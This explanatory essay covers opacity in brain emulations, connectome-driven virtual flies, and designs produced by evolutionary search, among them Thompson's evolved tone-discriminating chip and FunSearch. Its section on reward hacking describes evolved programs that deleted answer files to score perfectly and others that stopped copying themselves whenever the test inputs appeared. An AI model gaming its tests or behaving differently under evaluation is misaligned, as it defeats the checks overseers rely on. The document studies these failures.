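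The "digital sphinx" has the brain of a worm and the body of a fly. Its brain is a model of the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, with the strength of each connection based on the number of synapses in the real worm. The body has six legs, moved by 42 motors, and 148 sensors that measure the position and movement of the body and legs. Brunton's team sent the sensor readings to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections, regardless of whether a neuron normally responds to touch, chemicals or something else. They never trained or adjusted these connections.

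At the other end, they added an artificial neural network, the decoder, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. They trained the decoder by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries different actions and adjusts itself to raise its score. The score depended on how closely the legs' movements matched those recorded from real flies.

The sphinx learned to walk with the joint angles and leg coordination of a living fly. But worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in its whole body, so the worm's wiring cannot contain instructions for walking like a fly.

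All the learning took place in the decoder. As the legs move, their sensors activate the worm's network, which produces many slightly different versions of the stepping rhythm. The decoder learns to combine these into the next movement. Almost any network with varied enough activity could do this, and Brunton's team expected that a randomly wired one would have worked just as well. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who was not involved, told The Transmitter that even a network of 300 neurons has enough randomness for somebody to map its activity to a fly's legs.

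A lifelike walk is therefore very weak evidence that a brain model is faithful, because a trained decoder can produce one whether the model is right or wrong. The sphinx simulates walking and has a real connectome inside it, but the biology of worms would explain little about why it lifts its left foreleg. Finding out would require examining the decoder, which is a trained network like any other.

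The experiment doesn't prove that Eon's brain model is equally irrelevant to what its fly does. The sphinx's decoder could learn any relationship between neurons and legs, whereas Eon used a few command neurons whose roles biologists had already investigated in living flies. But Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus thought that a random network connected to the same body in the same way might also produce a walking fly, and that Eon had not published enough detail to show that its own model was any better. Cowley suggested replacing the connectome with random wiring to see whether the behaviour survives. If the virtual fly still found its food and groomed itself at the right moments, those behaviours would not depend on the copied wiring. Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy".

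In September 2026, after Janelia released the wiring of a male fly's entire central nervous system, people posted videos of fly brains playing the games *Beat Saber* and *Doom*, driving a robot and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault looked for the code and found that most of the demonstrations he could check didn't show a brain turning sensation into action. The creator of the *Beat Saber* fly said that it was overtrained on one piece of music and couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw. In other projects, the program trained on top of the connectome was so flexible that Mineault considered the connectome "beside the point".

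The new map includes the nerve cord, which carries commands from the brain to the legs. This should let researchers replace some of the trained or hand-made connections with copied ones, although Mineault still considers a complete loop from sensation to movement an unsolved research problem.

### Reading, pausing and altering every neuron

If somebody eventually builds a faithful emulation, its owners may hope to understand it before long, because it would be much easier to study than a brain. They could read every neuron at every moment. Unlike biologists studying a living fly, they could also rerun the same second of activity. They could save the whole state, silence a neuron, watch what happens over the next second, then restore the saved state and try another neuron.

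These are real advantages, but Jonas and Kording had the same access to their chip, and it didn't lead them to the chip's design. The number of possible experiments also grows very quickly. Testing each of 140,000 fly neurons alone, at one second of computing per test, would take about 39 hours. But imagine that either of two neurons can trigger an escape jump. Silencing one of them changes nothing, because the other still works, and an experimenter who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters. To find such cases, she has to silence neurons in pairs. The number of pairs is

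140,000 × 139,999 / 2 ≈ 9.8 billion,

which would take 310 years at the same rate, or nearly four months on a thousand computers. Groups of three would keep the thousand computers busy for more than 14,000 years. All this would cover only one behaviour in one situation, and the result would be a gigantic table of effects. Somebody would still have to find an explanation in it.

In practice, researchers would narrow the search, for example by testing only pairs of neurons that are directly connected. The fly model has about 50 million synapses, so there are at most 50 million such pairs, and the thousand computers could test them all in 14 hours. This would miss the two escape neurons if they work in parallel without being directly connected. A better shortcut is to silence all the neurons of a type together, since many neurons in the brain are of the same type. The model of vision that Eon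 borrowed covers tens of thousands of neurons but only 64 types. Silencing two types at a time leaves 2,016 pairs, which one computer could test in just over half an hour.

Researchers have explained some parts of the fly's brain. Mineault describes a ring of neurons that serves as an internal compass. When the fly turns, activity moves round the ring to track the direction the fly is facing. Nobody designed this circuit, yet its layout is visible in the wiring and a person can describe its job in one sentence. Computer models are also helping to explain the remaining parts. Eon cites a group that predicted the roles of particular command neurons by switching them on in a model, as the owners of an emulation might hope to do.

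Flies are a favourable case, however, because their brains are wired in much the same way from one fly to the next, and the wiring determines much of what they do. Mineault contrasts this with the mammalian cortex, where much more depends on learning. In an emulated person, the circuits that store a grudge or a political opinion would depend on that person's history, and there might be no standard layout to look for. There would also be about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> pairs of neurons, so researchers would rely on shortcuts far more than they do with flies.

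How much errors in the copy would matter depends on what people wanted to learn. If the strengths of the connections from A and B to C were wrong, a biologist who experimented on the emulation would draw false conclusions about the animal. The errors would matter less to a safety engineer, because she is worried about the emulation itself and could learn how it works by experimenting on it. But she could no longer rely on what biologists know about the original, and she might not realise this.

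### Predicting a copy as we predict people

Some people are content to leave the mechanism unexplained, arguing that an emulated person would be a person and that we have a great deal of experience with people. In a blog post about ways of building an intelligent machine, O'Callahan (2013) reasoned that we would know roughly what to expect from a copied adult. He was less confident about emulating an infant's brain and letting it grow up inside a computer. He thought the result would probably be more humanlike than a machine designed from scratch, but its childhood would be so unlike a normal one that nobody could say what kind of person it would become.

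This argument is stronger than it may first appear. The office worker bases her prediction of her colleague's reaction on ten years of watching him and a lifetime among other people, not on neuroscience. If he is copied accurately, the same evidence applies to the copy. We would have nothing like this much evidence about a new kind of AI.

But this depends on how accurate the copy is, and a conversation may be a poor test of accuracy. Suppose the makers get the fast electrical signals right but make a small mistake in the slower rules by which synapses change. The copied colleague tells his old jokes and recognises his friends, but over the following weeks he remembers too little, or remembers slights too well, and gradually becomes somebody else. Benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety, show that this is possible, since they can prevent people from forming new memories while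 leaving them able to chat. The sphinx is another reason to distrust appearances, since a trained component can produce convincing behaviour on top of a brain model that contributes almost nothing.

Checking the inside of the copy would be safer, and it doesn't require an explanation of how the brain works. Researchers can compare the firing of a copied neuron with that of the original without knowing what the neuron is for. But Zanichelli and colleagues expect that researchers will be able to record only a limited share of the individual neurons in large brains for the foreseeable future, so the makers of a human emulation would have few measurements to compare it with. They also couldn't take more measurements once they had sliced the brain.

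Even a perfect copy would have human failings, including the capacity for mental illness, and it would live in conditions that no human has experienced. If the office worker's emulated colleague ran a hundred times faster than a biological person, he would live through more than six months in a weekend and wait days for the answer to a simple question. His friends know how he behaves when he is bored for an afternoon, but not how he would behave after months of near-solitude.

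Early emulations probably couldn't run that fast. Schons estimates that a human brain made of the simplest model neurons would need about 20,000 graphics processors and would still lose speed, because the processors would spend most of their time moving data. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concluded that it would be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, since slower computers would make its effects on society more gradual. But Schons thinks the main obstacle is now the shortage of biological data. If so, computers will keep improving while researchers collect the data, and by the time a human emulation is possible, it may be cheap to run many of them quickly.

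A Gizmodo article based on an interview with Sandberg pointed out that others could copy, erase or edit an emulation, and that pirated copies might circulate. A company that trusts one careful accountant might make ten thousand copies of her. At first, the copies would all have her good judgment, but they would also share her blind spots, and an argument that persuaded one of them to help with a fraud might persuade them all. Such a workforce would also be unfamiliar, because people's experience with large groups of accountants comes from groups whose members differ from one another.

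For Eckersley and Sandberg, much of the danger therefore depends on computer security. They judged emulation to be comparatively safe if computer owners can stop others from stealing processing time, and more likely to destabilise international politics if they can't. They also tentatively favoured open research and open-source software, provided that people can secure the computers that run emulations. If computers are hopelessly insecure, openness may make matters worse. These concerns depend little on whether anybody understands the copied brain.

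Copying would also give people a new way to predict what an emulation will do. Before asking the accountant to approve a large payment, her employer could save her state, start a second copy, give it the request and see what it does. If the software always responds to identical inputs in the same way, the original will make the same decision when given the same request. The employer doesn't need an explanation of how she thinks. But the method covers only situations that somebody has tried, and the test may wrong the copy, if the copy is a person too. Every opaque system raises the question of how far such tests can support a safety case.

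Familiarity helps least once an emulation starts to change itself. An emulated engineer might try to sharpen his memory by altering the rules that govern his synapses. If nobody understands how the brain produces memory or character, he has to try changes, most of which will probably do harm, and keep those that seem to help. A version of him that scores better on memory tests might also care less about other people, and might not see this as a problem. He could adopt changes slowly and have unaltered copies of himself inspect the results, but each accepted change would still make his friends' knowledge of him a little less relevant.

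In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon presented joint work with Carl Shulman. They considered emulation "not a stable resting point" but thought it might still help people build safe AI. On this view, the familiar human copies are useful as researchers who can work on the problem until something less familiar replaces them. The familiarity argument then has to hold only for as long as that work takes.

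### Systems that borrow part of a brain

Research toward whole-brain emulation will probably let people copy useful parts of the human brain long before they can copy all of it. Researchers might work out the rule that lets a child learn a word after hearing it once or twice, or build an accurate model of a small patch of cortex. AI developers could then add that rule or model to a trained network. The resulting system might learn far more efficiently than earlier ones, but it would not be a copy of a person whose friends could predict its behavior. The familiarity argument would not apply to it, because that argument covers only complete and accurate copies.

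The missing data makes hybrids especially likely. Where nobody has measured how a neuron or a synapse behaves, the makers may train a neural network to fill the gap, rewarding it when the whole system performs well. Finding a part that works is much easier than finding the part that a human brain uses, so each repair could make the system more capable but little or no more human. It might talk like a particular woman for half a minute and then become less like her as its artificial learning rules took over. Anyone trying to explain its behaviour would have to understand a copied mechanism and a trained one, joined at places where biology and the training code are of little help.

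Some opponents of emulation research conclude that it is harmful unless it succeeds completely. They doubt that a project could avoid this harm by copying a whole brain without studying it, because researchers would first have to test their methods on small pieces of brain. They also don't expect the partial results to stay secret, because other companies would profit from them.

That conclusion depends on how much AI developers would gain. Brain research seems to have contributed little to recent progress in AI, and human emulation is probably decades away, so other AI systems may make the borrowed parts obsolete before they are available. The gain also depends on the kind of brain research. A wiring map without learning rules might be of little use to developers, because evolution fitted that wiring to biological neurons, which behave quite differently from artificial ones. Better models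 of how neurons learn would be more useful. But this distinction may not hold, because developers could train an artificial network to imitate large recordings of brain activity without understanding the recordings or copying the wiring.

Eckersley and Sandberg also thought it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be a larger population of emulations at the start. They put less weight on this than on their argument about slow computers. Copying brains before we can explain them is an unusual suggestion for anyone worried about opaque machines. A better explanation of the brain would help people check and repair an emulation, but it would also help them build powerful systems that have some of a brain's abilities without its familiar character.

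## Evolutionary search: why its products can resist explanation

Biological evolution produced the brains that emulators hope to copy, and this history may be part of why brains are hard to explain. Evolutionary search lets researchers study the same kind of process on a much smaller scale. Some of the resulting designs are very hard to explain, even though researchers write the fitness function and can keep every ancestor, and the finished design may have only a hundred components.

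### What the score leaves out

The score in an evolutionary search usually measures only what a candidate does. Suppose a search for a formula that adds one to a number tests each candidate on x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The formulas x + 1 and (3x + 3) / 3 both get every answer right, so they score the same, although people find x + 1 easier to read. A programmer who had written the longer formula would probably simplify it, if only because somebody would have to read it later.

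The search also builds on anything that raises the score, including things nobody meant it to use. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. One concerns GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. In some experiments, a candidate's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and the test gave every candidate full marks when those files were missing.

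Chips of the same model are never quite identical, and an evolved circuit can also come to depend on the peculiarities of one chip. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded the same hand-made oscillator, a circuit that repeatedly switches on and off, onto four chips of one model. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 million cycles per second, a difference of nearly 6 percent. Engineers normally design circuits so that such differences don't matter, but a search that tests every candidate on the same chip doesn't select against designs that depend on them.

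An ordinary score also doesn't reward a design for giving separate jobs to separate parts. Some showers have one control for temperature and another for the amount of water, while others have a hot tap and a cold tap that each affect both. A fitness function that measured only the water would score the two showers equally. A shower with two taps is still easy to explain, but in a design with a hundred parts that each affect several things, an explanation of any one part may have to mention most of the others. Some searches include a pressure towards separate parts, but only because somebody added it.

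### Code that does nothing

In *genetic programming*, the candidates are programs, which researchers often represent as trees. Each fork in a tree is an operation, and the branches below it supply the values to combine. A search for x + 1 might produce this one:

```
+
├── +
│   ├── x
│   └── 1
└── ×
    ├── −
    │   ├── x
    │   └── x
    └── +
        ├── ×
        │   ├── x
        │   └── x
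        └── 7
```

Written on one line, the formula is (x + 1) + (x − x) × (x × x + 7). If x is 3, the first bracket gives 4, x − x gives 0 and x × x + 7 gives 16. Zero times 16 is 0, so the answer is 4. Because x − x is always 0, the formula equals x + 1 for every x. The tree has 13 nodes, counting each operation, number and occurrence of x, but x + 1 needs only three.

Researchers borrow the term *introns* from genetics for code that has no effect on the result, and they call the tendency of evolved programs to keep growing *bloat*. According to *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025), early studies found that introns make up most of the code in evolved programs.

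One explanation is that dead code protects working code. Many searches produce new programs by *crossover*, which replaces a randomly chosen branch of one program with a branch from another. If the program is x + 1, a replacement at any of its three nodes will usually ruin it. In the larger tree, five of the 13 nodes belong to x × x + 7, and replacing any of those five does no harm, because the tree multiplies the result by zero. If this dead part grew to 95 nodes, the tree would have 103, and about 92 percent of replacements would be harmless. The larger program scores no better than the smaller one, but more of its offspring keep that score. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) traces this theory to Andrew Singleton.

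Another explanation is that there are far more long programs than short ones that do the same thing. *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (2013) lists this as one of several rival theories. With only x, the digits 0 to 9, addition, subtraction and multiplication, there are two ways to write x + 1 with three nodes (x + 1 and 1 + x). In the 13-node tree, the dead part alone can take 11,979 forms without changing shape, since each of its three values can be x or any digit and each of its two operations can be addition, subtraction or multiplication. A search that drifts among equally good programs will therefore mostly drift towards long ones. It has plenty of room to do so because, as *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* points out, every program has a shortest form but no longest one.

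*On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) reports Walter Tackett's 1994 finding that programs grew faster when selection was stronger and did not bloat at all when the search ignored fitness. So bloat needs selection, but this doesn't settle which theory is right. Without selection, a program gains nothing from protecting its working code, and nothing keeps the search among programs that do the same thing.

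People can remove dead code, but it is safer to wait until the end of the search. *2019 Evolutionary Algorithms Review* (2019) warns that removing it early can harm the search, and researchers have found that pruning it in every generation makes the results significantly worse.

Even then, it can be hard to tell which code is dead. In the example, x − x looks as useless as the branch beside it, but it keeps that branch from affecting the answer. If a mutation turned it into x − 1, the answer for x = 3 would jump from 4 to 36. Some code is also dead only on the inputs that somebody has tried. The formula

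x + 1 + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)

gives the right answer in all five tests, because the long product is zero each time. For x = 5 it gives 126. Anyone who looks for dead code by deleting pieces and repeating the tests will delete the product and end up with x + 1, which happens to be what they wanted. In another program, the piece that never affects a test might be the one that handles a rare emergency correctly.

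Bloat is probably the least serious of these obstacles. Mitchell found it a lot of work to extract the core of an evolved program by hand, but software can do much of that work. The core may still be very hard to explain, as one small circuit shows.

### A circuit that tells two tones apart

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex describes an attempt to evolve a circuit on a real chip without making it follow the normal rules of circuit design. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small components called cells. A computer can change the cells' functions and connections by loading a string of bits.

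The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1 kHz from one of 10 kHz by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock or a few extra components to act as a timer, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell reacts in under 5 nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the lower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the cells could not do the job by themselves.

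Thompson let the search use a 10-by-10-cell corner of the chip. A string of 1,800 bits, or 18 per cell, described the circuit. The search started with 50 random strings and tested each on the chip with five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score was the difference between the circuit's average output voltages for the two tones. The next generation kept the best string unchanged. Its other 49 strings came mainly from higher-scoring parents, with some recombination and an average of 2.7 mutations each. At five seconds per test, 5,000 generations took more than two weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project.

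He did have to choose the score carefully. In earlier experiments, he counted only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a digital 0 from a digital 1. That score couldn't reward small improvements, so the search failed. The measuring equipment also reacted slightly differently to the two frequencies. Without a correction, a useless circuit that passed its input straight to its output would have scored a few points, and the search would have got stuck on that circuit.

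The best circuit in the first generation output 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input. By generation 1,400, its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. Thompson thought the waveforms seen on the way to the final design would look "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. By generation 3,500, the best circuit worked apart from rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100.

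Digital designers treat a cell as a logic gate whose output is either 0 or 1. They normally use a clock, or some other form of coordination, so that gates settle before other parts of the circuit respond to them. But a gate is made of transistors, and its voltage passes through every value in between. In Thompson's circuit, many cells fed their outputs back to their own inputs through uncoordinated loops, so the intermediate voltages could affect the result.

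Designing such a circuit on paper would require equations for the electrical interactions between all the pieces of metal and silicon. Thompson explains that this is impractical, so designers divide a circuit into modules, as programmers divide a program. The search didn't need modules because it tested each circuit on the real chip. Thompson found none in the final layout, which didn't surprise him, since nothing in the search favoured them.

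To find which cells mattered, Thompson had a program fix one cell at a time at a constant output and leave it fixed if the circuit still worked. The program missed the damage from fixing some cells because each had only a small effect, although fixing all of them caused a noticeable loss. He had to check these cases by watching the output on an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. In the end, 32 cells remained. He suggests that this kind of search may favour circuits that use few cells, because mutations in unused cells do no harm, much as genetic programming favours programs with a lot of dead code.

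A few of the 32 cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held their values constant. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

Retellings often make these cells sound even stranger. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) reports that the circuit used 37 cells and could no longer tell the tones apart if Thompson disabled any one of the five disconnected ones. The figure of 37 may come from counting these five twice, since 32 plus 5 is 37. In the original paper, disabling one of the disconnected cells in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or a slight delay. Disabling another, in the bottom right, caused severe problems, but two working connections also ran through that cell.

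The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. At about 31°C, its output was a steady 5 volts for frequencies above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz, a comfortable margin for both tones. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the higher tone began to drop briefly to 0. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows to the evening air, the output for the lower tone began to jump briefly to 5 volts. The circuit worked perfectly across the range of about ten degrees that had occurred during the search.

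When Thompson loaded the final population into a different part of the same chip, the score of the best circuit fell by about 7 percent. But another circuit in the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there. Another 100 generations of search restored perfect performance. The original circuit also worked less well on another chip of the same model.

In 2021, Whitley and colleagues saw a larger effect with an oscillator they had evolved on a modern chip. When they loaded it onto three other chips of the same model, it produced no measurable output on two and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. However, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) shows that Thompson's main result was not a fluke, since it presents another circuit that evolved to tell tones apart, on the same family of modern chips.

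As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing each candidate circuit on about ten chips at once. The chips would come from different batches and run at different temperatures and supply voltages, and the score would depend on how well the circuit worked on all of them. He later developed this idea into a controlled test environment that he called the Evolvatron. He thought the approach was promising but not certain to succeed, because the search would still test circuits under only some of the possible conditions.

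The plan does more to make circuits reliable than to make them understandable. A circuit that works on ten different chips can't depend much on the peculiarities of any one of them, so an analyst has less to explain. But its cells could still depend on each other in ways that are just as complicated.

### How much of the chip people could explain

Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later explained most of how the circuit worked, although the popular story ends with nobody having any idea. They warned that an evolved circuit may not divide clearly into parts with distinct functions, so they concentrated on questions an engineer would ask before using the circuit, above all whether it might suddenly misbehave after working properly for a long time.

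Some of their methods were closer to neuroscience than to electronic engineering. They disabled parts of the circuit, varied the temperature and the input, and measured signals inside the chip one at a time, although the extra wiring sometimes stopped the circuit from working. They monitored the circuit's power consumption, which depends on how fast its internal voltages change. They also simulated the circuit, built a copy from separate chips and examined its evolutionary ancestors.

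They first pretended that the cells were ordinary logic gates, which let them draw a normal circuit diagram with three groups of gates, A, B and C. Then they discovered that the circuit responds to the length of a single pulse. The input alternates between high and low, and each high pulse lasts half a millisecond in the lower tone and a twentieth of a millisecond in the higher one. A pulse has the following effects:

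1. When the input goes high, the feedback loops in A and B stop within 20 nanoseconds, and all the gates there settle at fixed values.
2. For the rest of the pulse, none of the gates changes, including those in C.
3. When the input goes low, A begins to oscillate. The first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation depend on how long the pulse was.
4. B and C turn this difference into a steady high or low output within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, and C mostly maintains that output while the rest of the circuit oscillates.

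The circuit therefore responded to the length of a pulse during which none of its gates switched. Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and searched for hidden activity. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. The signals they measured in each feedback loop didn't change, and a detector they designed to catch very short stray signals found none. Neither the simulation nor the copy could tell the tones apart. Thompson and Layzell also found the first ancestor that responded to the length of a pulse. Its logic diagram was identical to that of its immediate predecessor, which didn't respond.

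Some physical property of the chip must therefore have kept a trace of how long the pulse lasted. Thompson and Layzell ruled out several possibilities, including the chip heating itself up. Their best guess was that electric charge slowly built up or leaked away somewhere in the chip during the pulse, but they couldn't confirm it.

Thompson and Layzell did manage to explain the disconnected cells, which people usually find most mysterious. These cells lie on or beside the path of the signals from A to B and C, and the timing of those signals is crucial. They could simulate how B and C use A's oscillation, and changing the delays in that simulation had a similar effect to disabling the cells on the chip. The disconnected cells therefore seem to fine-tune the timing.

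Thompson and Layzell could also conclude that long-term misbehaviour was highly unlikely. Even a simple circuit with feedback can work normally for a long time, then suddenly switch to a different pattern of behaviour, perhaps permanently. The search tested each circuit for only five seconds at a time, so it would probably have missed such a fault. But every high pulse forces all the gates back to fixed values, which happens a thousand times a second even with the lower tone. A disturbance in the feedback loops therefore cannot build up over hours or days.

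This argument has a gap, because the unexplained trace must survive when the gates settle, or the circuit couldn't respond to the pulse's length. Something could therefore in principle build up there. The circuit's correct responses to single pulses make a build-up less worrying, because they suggest the circuit depends very little on what came earlier. The argument also doesn't cover ageing or changes in temperature. "Highly unlikely" therefore seems a fair description of the risk from the circuit's own dynamics, but an engineer would need other evidence that the circuit would last.

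Even so, the two researchers answered a practical question without knowing how the circuit measures time. They only needed to know whether a disturbance in the gates could persist from one pulse to the next. An engineer can sometimes answer a narrow question about an opaque system by finding the fact that the answer depends on.

### When the score is the problem

Evolved programs that cheat pose a different problem from evolved designs that are hard to understand, though stories about the two often appear together. When a GenProg candidate deleted the answer files, the fault lay in the fitness function. Lehman describes such cases as *reward hacking*, in which a search raises the score in an unexpected way without achieving what people wanted. The researchers discovered the problem by inspecting the programs, and a dishonest programmer could have exploited the same fault with one short, readable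 command.

Another case that Lehman and colleagues describe is less clear-cut. Charles Ofria was studying small programs that copy themselves and compete with each other. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so after every mutation his system ran the mutant in a separate test and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds in the main population stayed the same for a while, then began to rise. Ofria eventually realised that the test always used the same inputs and that the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

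Ofria gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. Certain tasks sped up the programs' copying, and the programs then evolved to do these tasks only some of the time. A program that did them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and might still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds down each line of descent and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

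Lehman and colleagues compare the programs to animals playing dead, but the programs didn't intend to deceive anyone. A mutation happened to stop a program from copying itself during the test, which let it survive and pass the mutation on to its descendants. The main fault was again in how Ofria selected the programs, because his test didn't measure how fast they copied elsewhere. The programs were also somewhat opaque to him, because the test results didn't reveal this response, but he could explain it in a sentence once he found it.

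Babak Hodjat's experiment is a much better example of opacity. He evolved sets of rules for a multiplexer, which selects one of several incoming signals and passes it on. Some of the rule sets seemed too small to do this correctly. The experimenters suspected an error in the scoring, so they tested every possible case, and the rules gave the right answer every time.

The explanation was that the software evaluated the rules in a particular order, and order can change what a rule means. Suppose somebody obeys only the first rule that applies, and her rules are "if it is raining, take an umbrella" and then "if it is cold, take a coat". On a cold, wet day she takes only the umbrella, so the second rule means "if it is cold and not raining", although it doesn't mention rain. Hodjat's solutions relied on the order of evaluation in a similar way. The score measured what he wanted, and the exhaustive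 test made the behaviour completely predictable, but nobody could have explained it from the rules alone.

Thompson's chip is similar. The score measured what he wanted under the conditions he tested, but part of the explanation lay in the physics of the chip, which an analyst who studied only the circuit diagram or the 1,800 bits would have missed.

Lehman and colleagues selected their 32 stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the stories can't show how often either problem occurs. But Lehman and colleagues think researchers are most often surprised because they selected for something other than what they intended. If so, most stories of this kind are better evidence that good fitness functions are hard to write than that evolved designs are hard to explain.

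## When evolved systems can be read

Many evolutionary searches produce results that people can read fairly easily, which suggests that evolution does not by itself make its products opaque. Readability may depend more on what people let the search build and what they select for.

### Searching for formulas

In *symbolic regression*, a program searches for a formula that fits a set of measurements. Researchers often use genetic programming for this, representing each formula as a tree like the one for x + 1. Suppose an astronomer supplies each planet's distance from the Sun, a, in multiples of the Earth's distance, and wants a formula for the length of the planet's year. The program might try the following candidates.

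| Candidate | Nodes | Mars | Jupiter | Saturn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 9.5 |
| a × a | 3 | 2.3 | 27.0 | 91.0 |
| a × √a | 4 | 1.9 | 11.9 | 29.5 |
| Actual length in Earth years | | 1.9 | 11.9 | 29.5 |

The successful candidate is Johannes Kepler's third law, published in 1619. A neural network could fit the same planets equally well, but it would give the astronomer a list of numbers. She can use the formula to work out in her head that a planet four times as far from the Sun has a year eight times as long.

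*Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why evolution is suited to producing readable systems. It can build candidates from parts that people already understand, such as arithmetic, rules or small decision trees, and it can score them on accuracy and simplicity together. Under such a score, the three-node version of x + 1 would beat the 13-node version. Gradient descent has trouble reducing the number of symbols in a formula because that number changes in whole steps, but an evolutionary algorithm only has to compare candidates. It can also return several formulas, from short and approximate to long and exact, and let a person choose.

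A system with thousands of parts may be unreadable even if each part is readable. Zhou and colleagues define a problem's complexity as the complexity of the simplest model that solves it accurately enough. If that model is very large, as it may be for Go, no process can produce a model that is both accurate enough and small.

Readable systems can also take a lot of resources to produce. Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael (2026), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies*, evolved lists of rules together with a neural network. The network turned pictures of handwritten digits into true-or-false facts, which the rules used to reach a decision. Later rules override earlier ones. A list might contain "if facts 5 and 6 are false, answer no", followed by "if facts 5 and 6 are false and fact 7 is true, answer yes". The order matters, as it did in Hodjat's experiment, but here the notation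 makes that clear.

Each search started with an empty list and tried to reproduce the decisions of a hidden list. Across 150 runs with 30 hidden lists, the median system ended up nearly 100 percent correct. An ordinary neural network did about as well with less computing, and Thoma and colleagues describe the extra computing as a tradeoff for interpretability.

The test somewhat favoured the method. Every hidden target was itself a list of rules, so a readable answer was certain to exist. Part of each finished system was still a neural network, and the rules don't explain how that network recognises a 7.

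### Searching for programs

Random changes to the text of a program usually break it. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, presented in *Nature* in December 2023, has a language model propose the changes instead. People write most of the program and leave one function for the search to improve. The model sees some of the best versions of that function so far and writes a new one. A scorer runs and rates the new version, and the process repeats.

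One task was to pack items of different sizes into as few boxes as possible, placing each item before seeing the next. A standard rule called *best fit* puts each item in the fullest box that has room for it. On test problems with 5,000 items, best fit used 3.98 percent more boxes than a theoretical lower limit, while FunSearch's rule used 0.68 percent more.

The researchers read the code to see how it used fewer boxes. The evolved rule puts an item in a nearly full box only if the item fills it almost exactly. Otherwise, it picks a box that will have more room left over.

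Suppose two open boxes have 40 and 60 litres free, and items of 30, 40 and 30 litres arrive. Best fit puts the first item in the fuller box, leaving 10 litres free. The second item goes in the other box and leaves 20, so the third needs a new box. The evolved rule, which a warehouse worker could learn in a minute, would put the first item in the emptier box. That leaves gaps of 40 and 30 litres, which the next two items fill exactly.

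Reading the code also helped with a mathematical problem about *cap sets*. These are sets of points with no three in a line, on a grid that has three positions in each direction and wraps round at the edges. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. For a related construction in 12 dimensions, the researchers noticed that the winning program treated the coordinates as four groups of three, in a symmetrical way. They then searched only for constructions with this symmetry, and got better results in higher dimensions.

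Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) can change whole programs instead of a single function. It produced a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google says the rule recovers 0.7 percent of its worldwide computing capacity. The company preferred it to a neural-network approach partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do.

AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. Here the evolved program was itself a search that used gradient descent. Engineers can read that program, and anyone can check the resulting method with algebra. But the method is a long list of coefficients, and nobody can see from the list why 48 multiplications are enough.

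The way people score a program also affects how much they can learn from it. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, sometimes scoring a program on many sizes of the same problem. A program that only stores the answer for one size scores badly this way, so the highest-scoring programs are more likely to contain a general pattern that a mathematician can use.

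Someone who can follow every line of an evolved program may still not know why it works. Kepler's formula was easy to read in 1619, but nobody could explain it until Isaac Newton derived it from gravity in 1687. A plausible explanation for FunSearch's packing rule is that small gaps usually go to waste. But one published version consists mainly of cut-offs for how much space an item may leave, and nothing in the code explains their exact values. Presumably they suited the problems used in the search, so a company that packs very different goods would have to test the rule again.

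Even so, such a reader has a much easier task than Thompson had with his 1,800 bits. The code is readable partly because the language model learned to write it from human programmers' code. This supports the view that how easily a system can be understood depends more on its form than on whether it evolved.

### Charging for connections

An evolved neural network has no named functions or familiar formulas, but it may have parts that do separate jobs. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested whether selecting networks by a different score could produce such parts. Each network took eight on/off pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and the network had to indicate whether both sides contained one. An engineer would probably build a detector for each side and then combine their answers.

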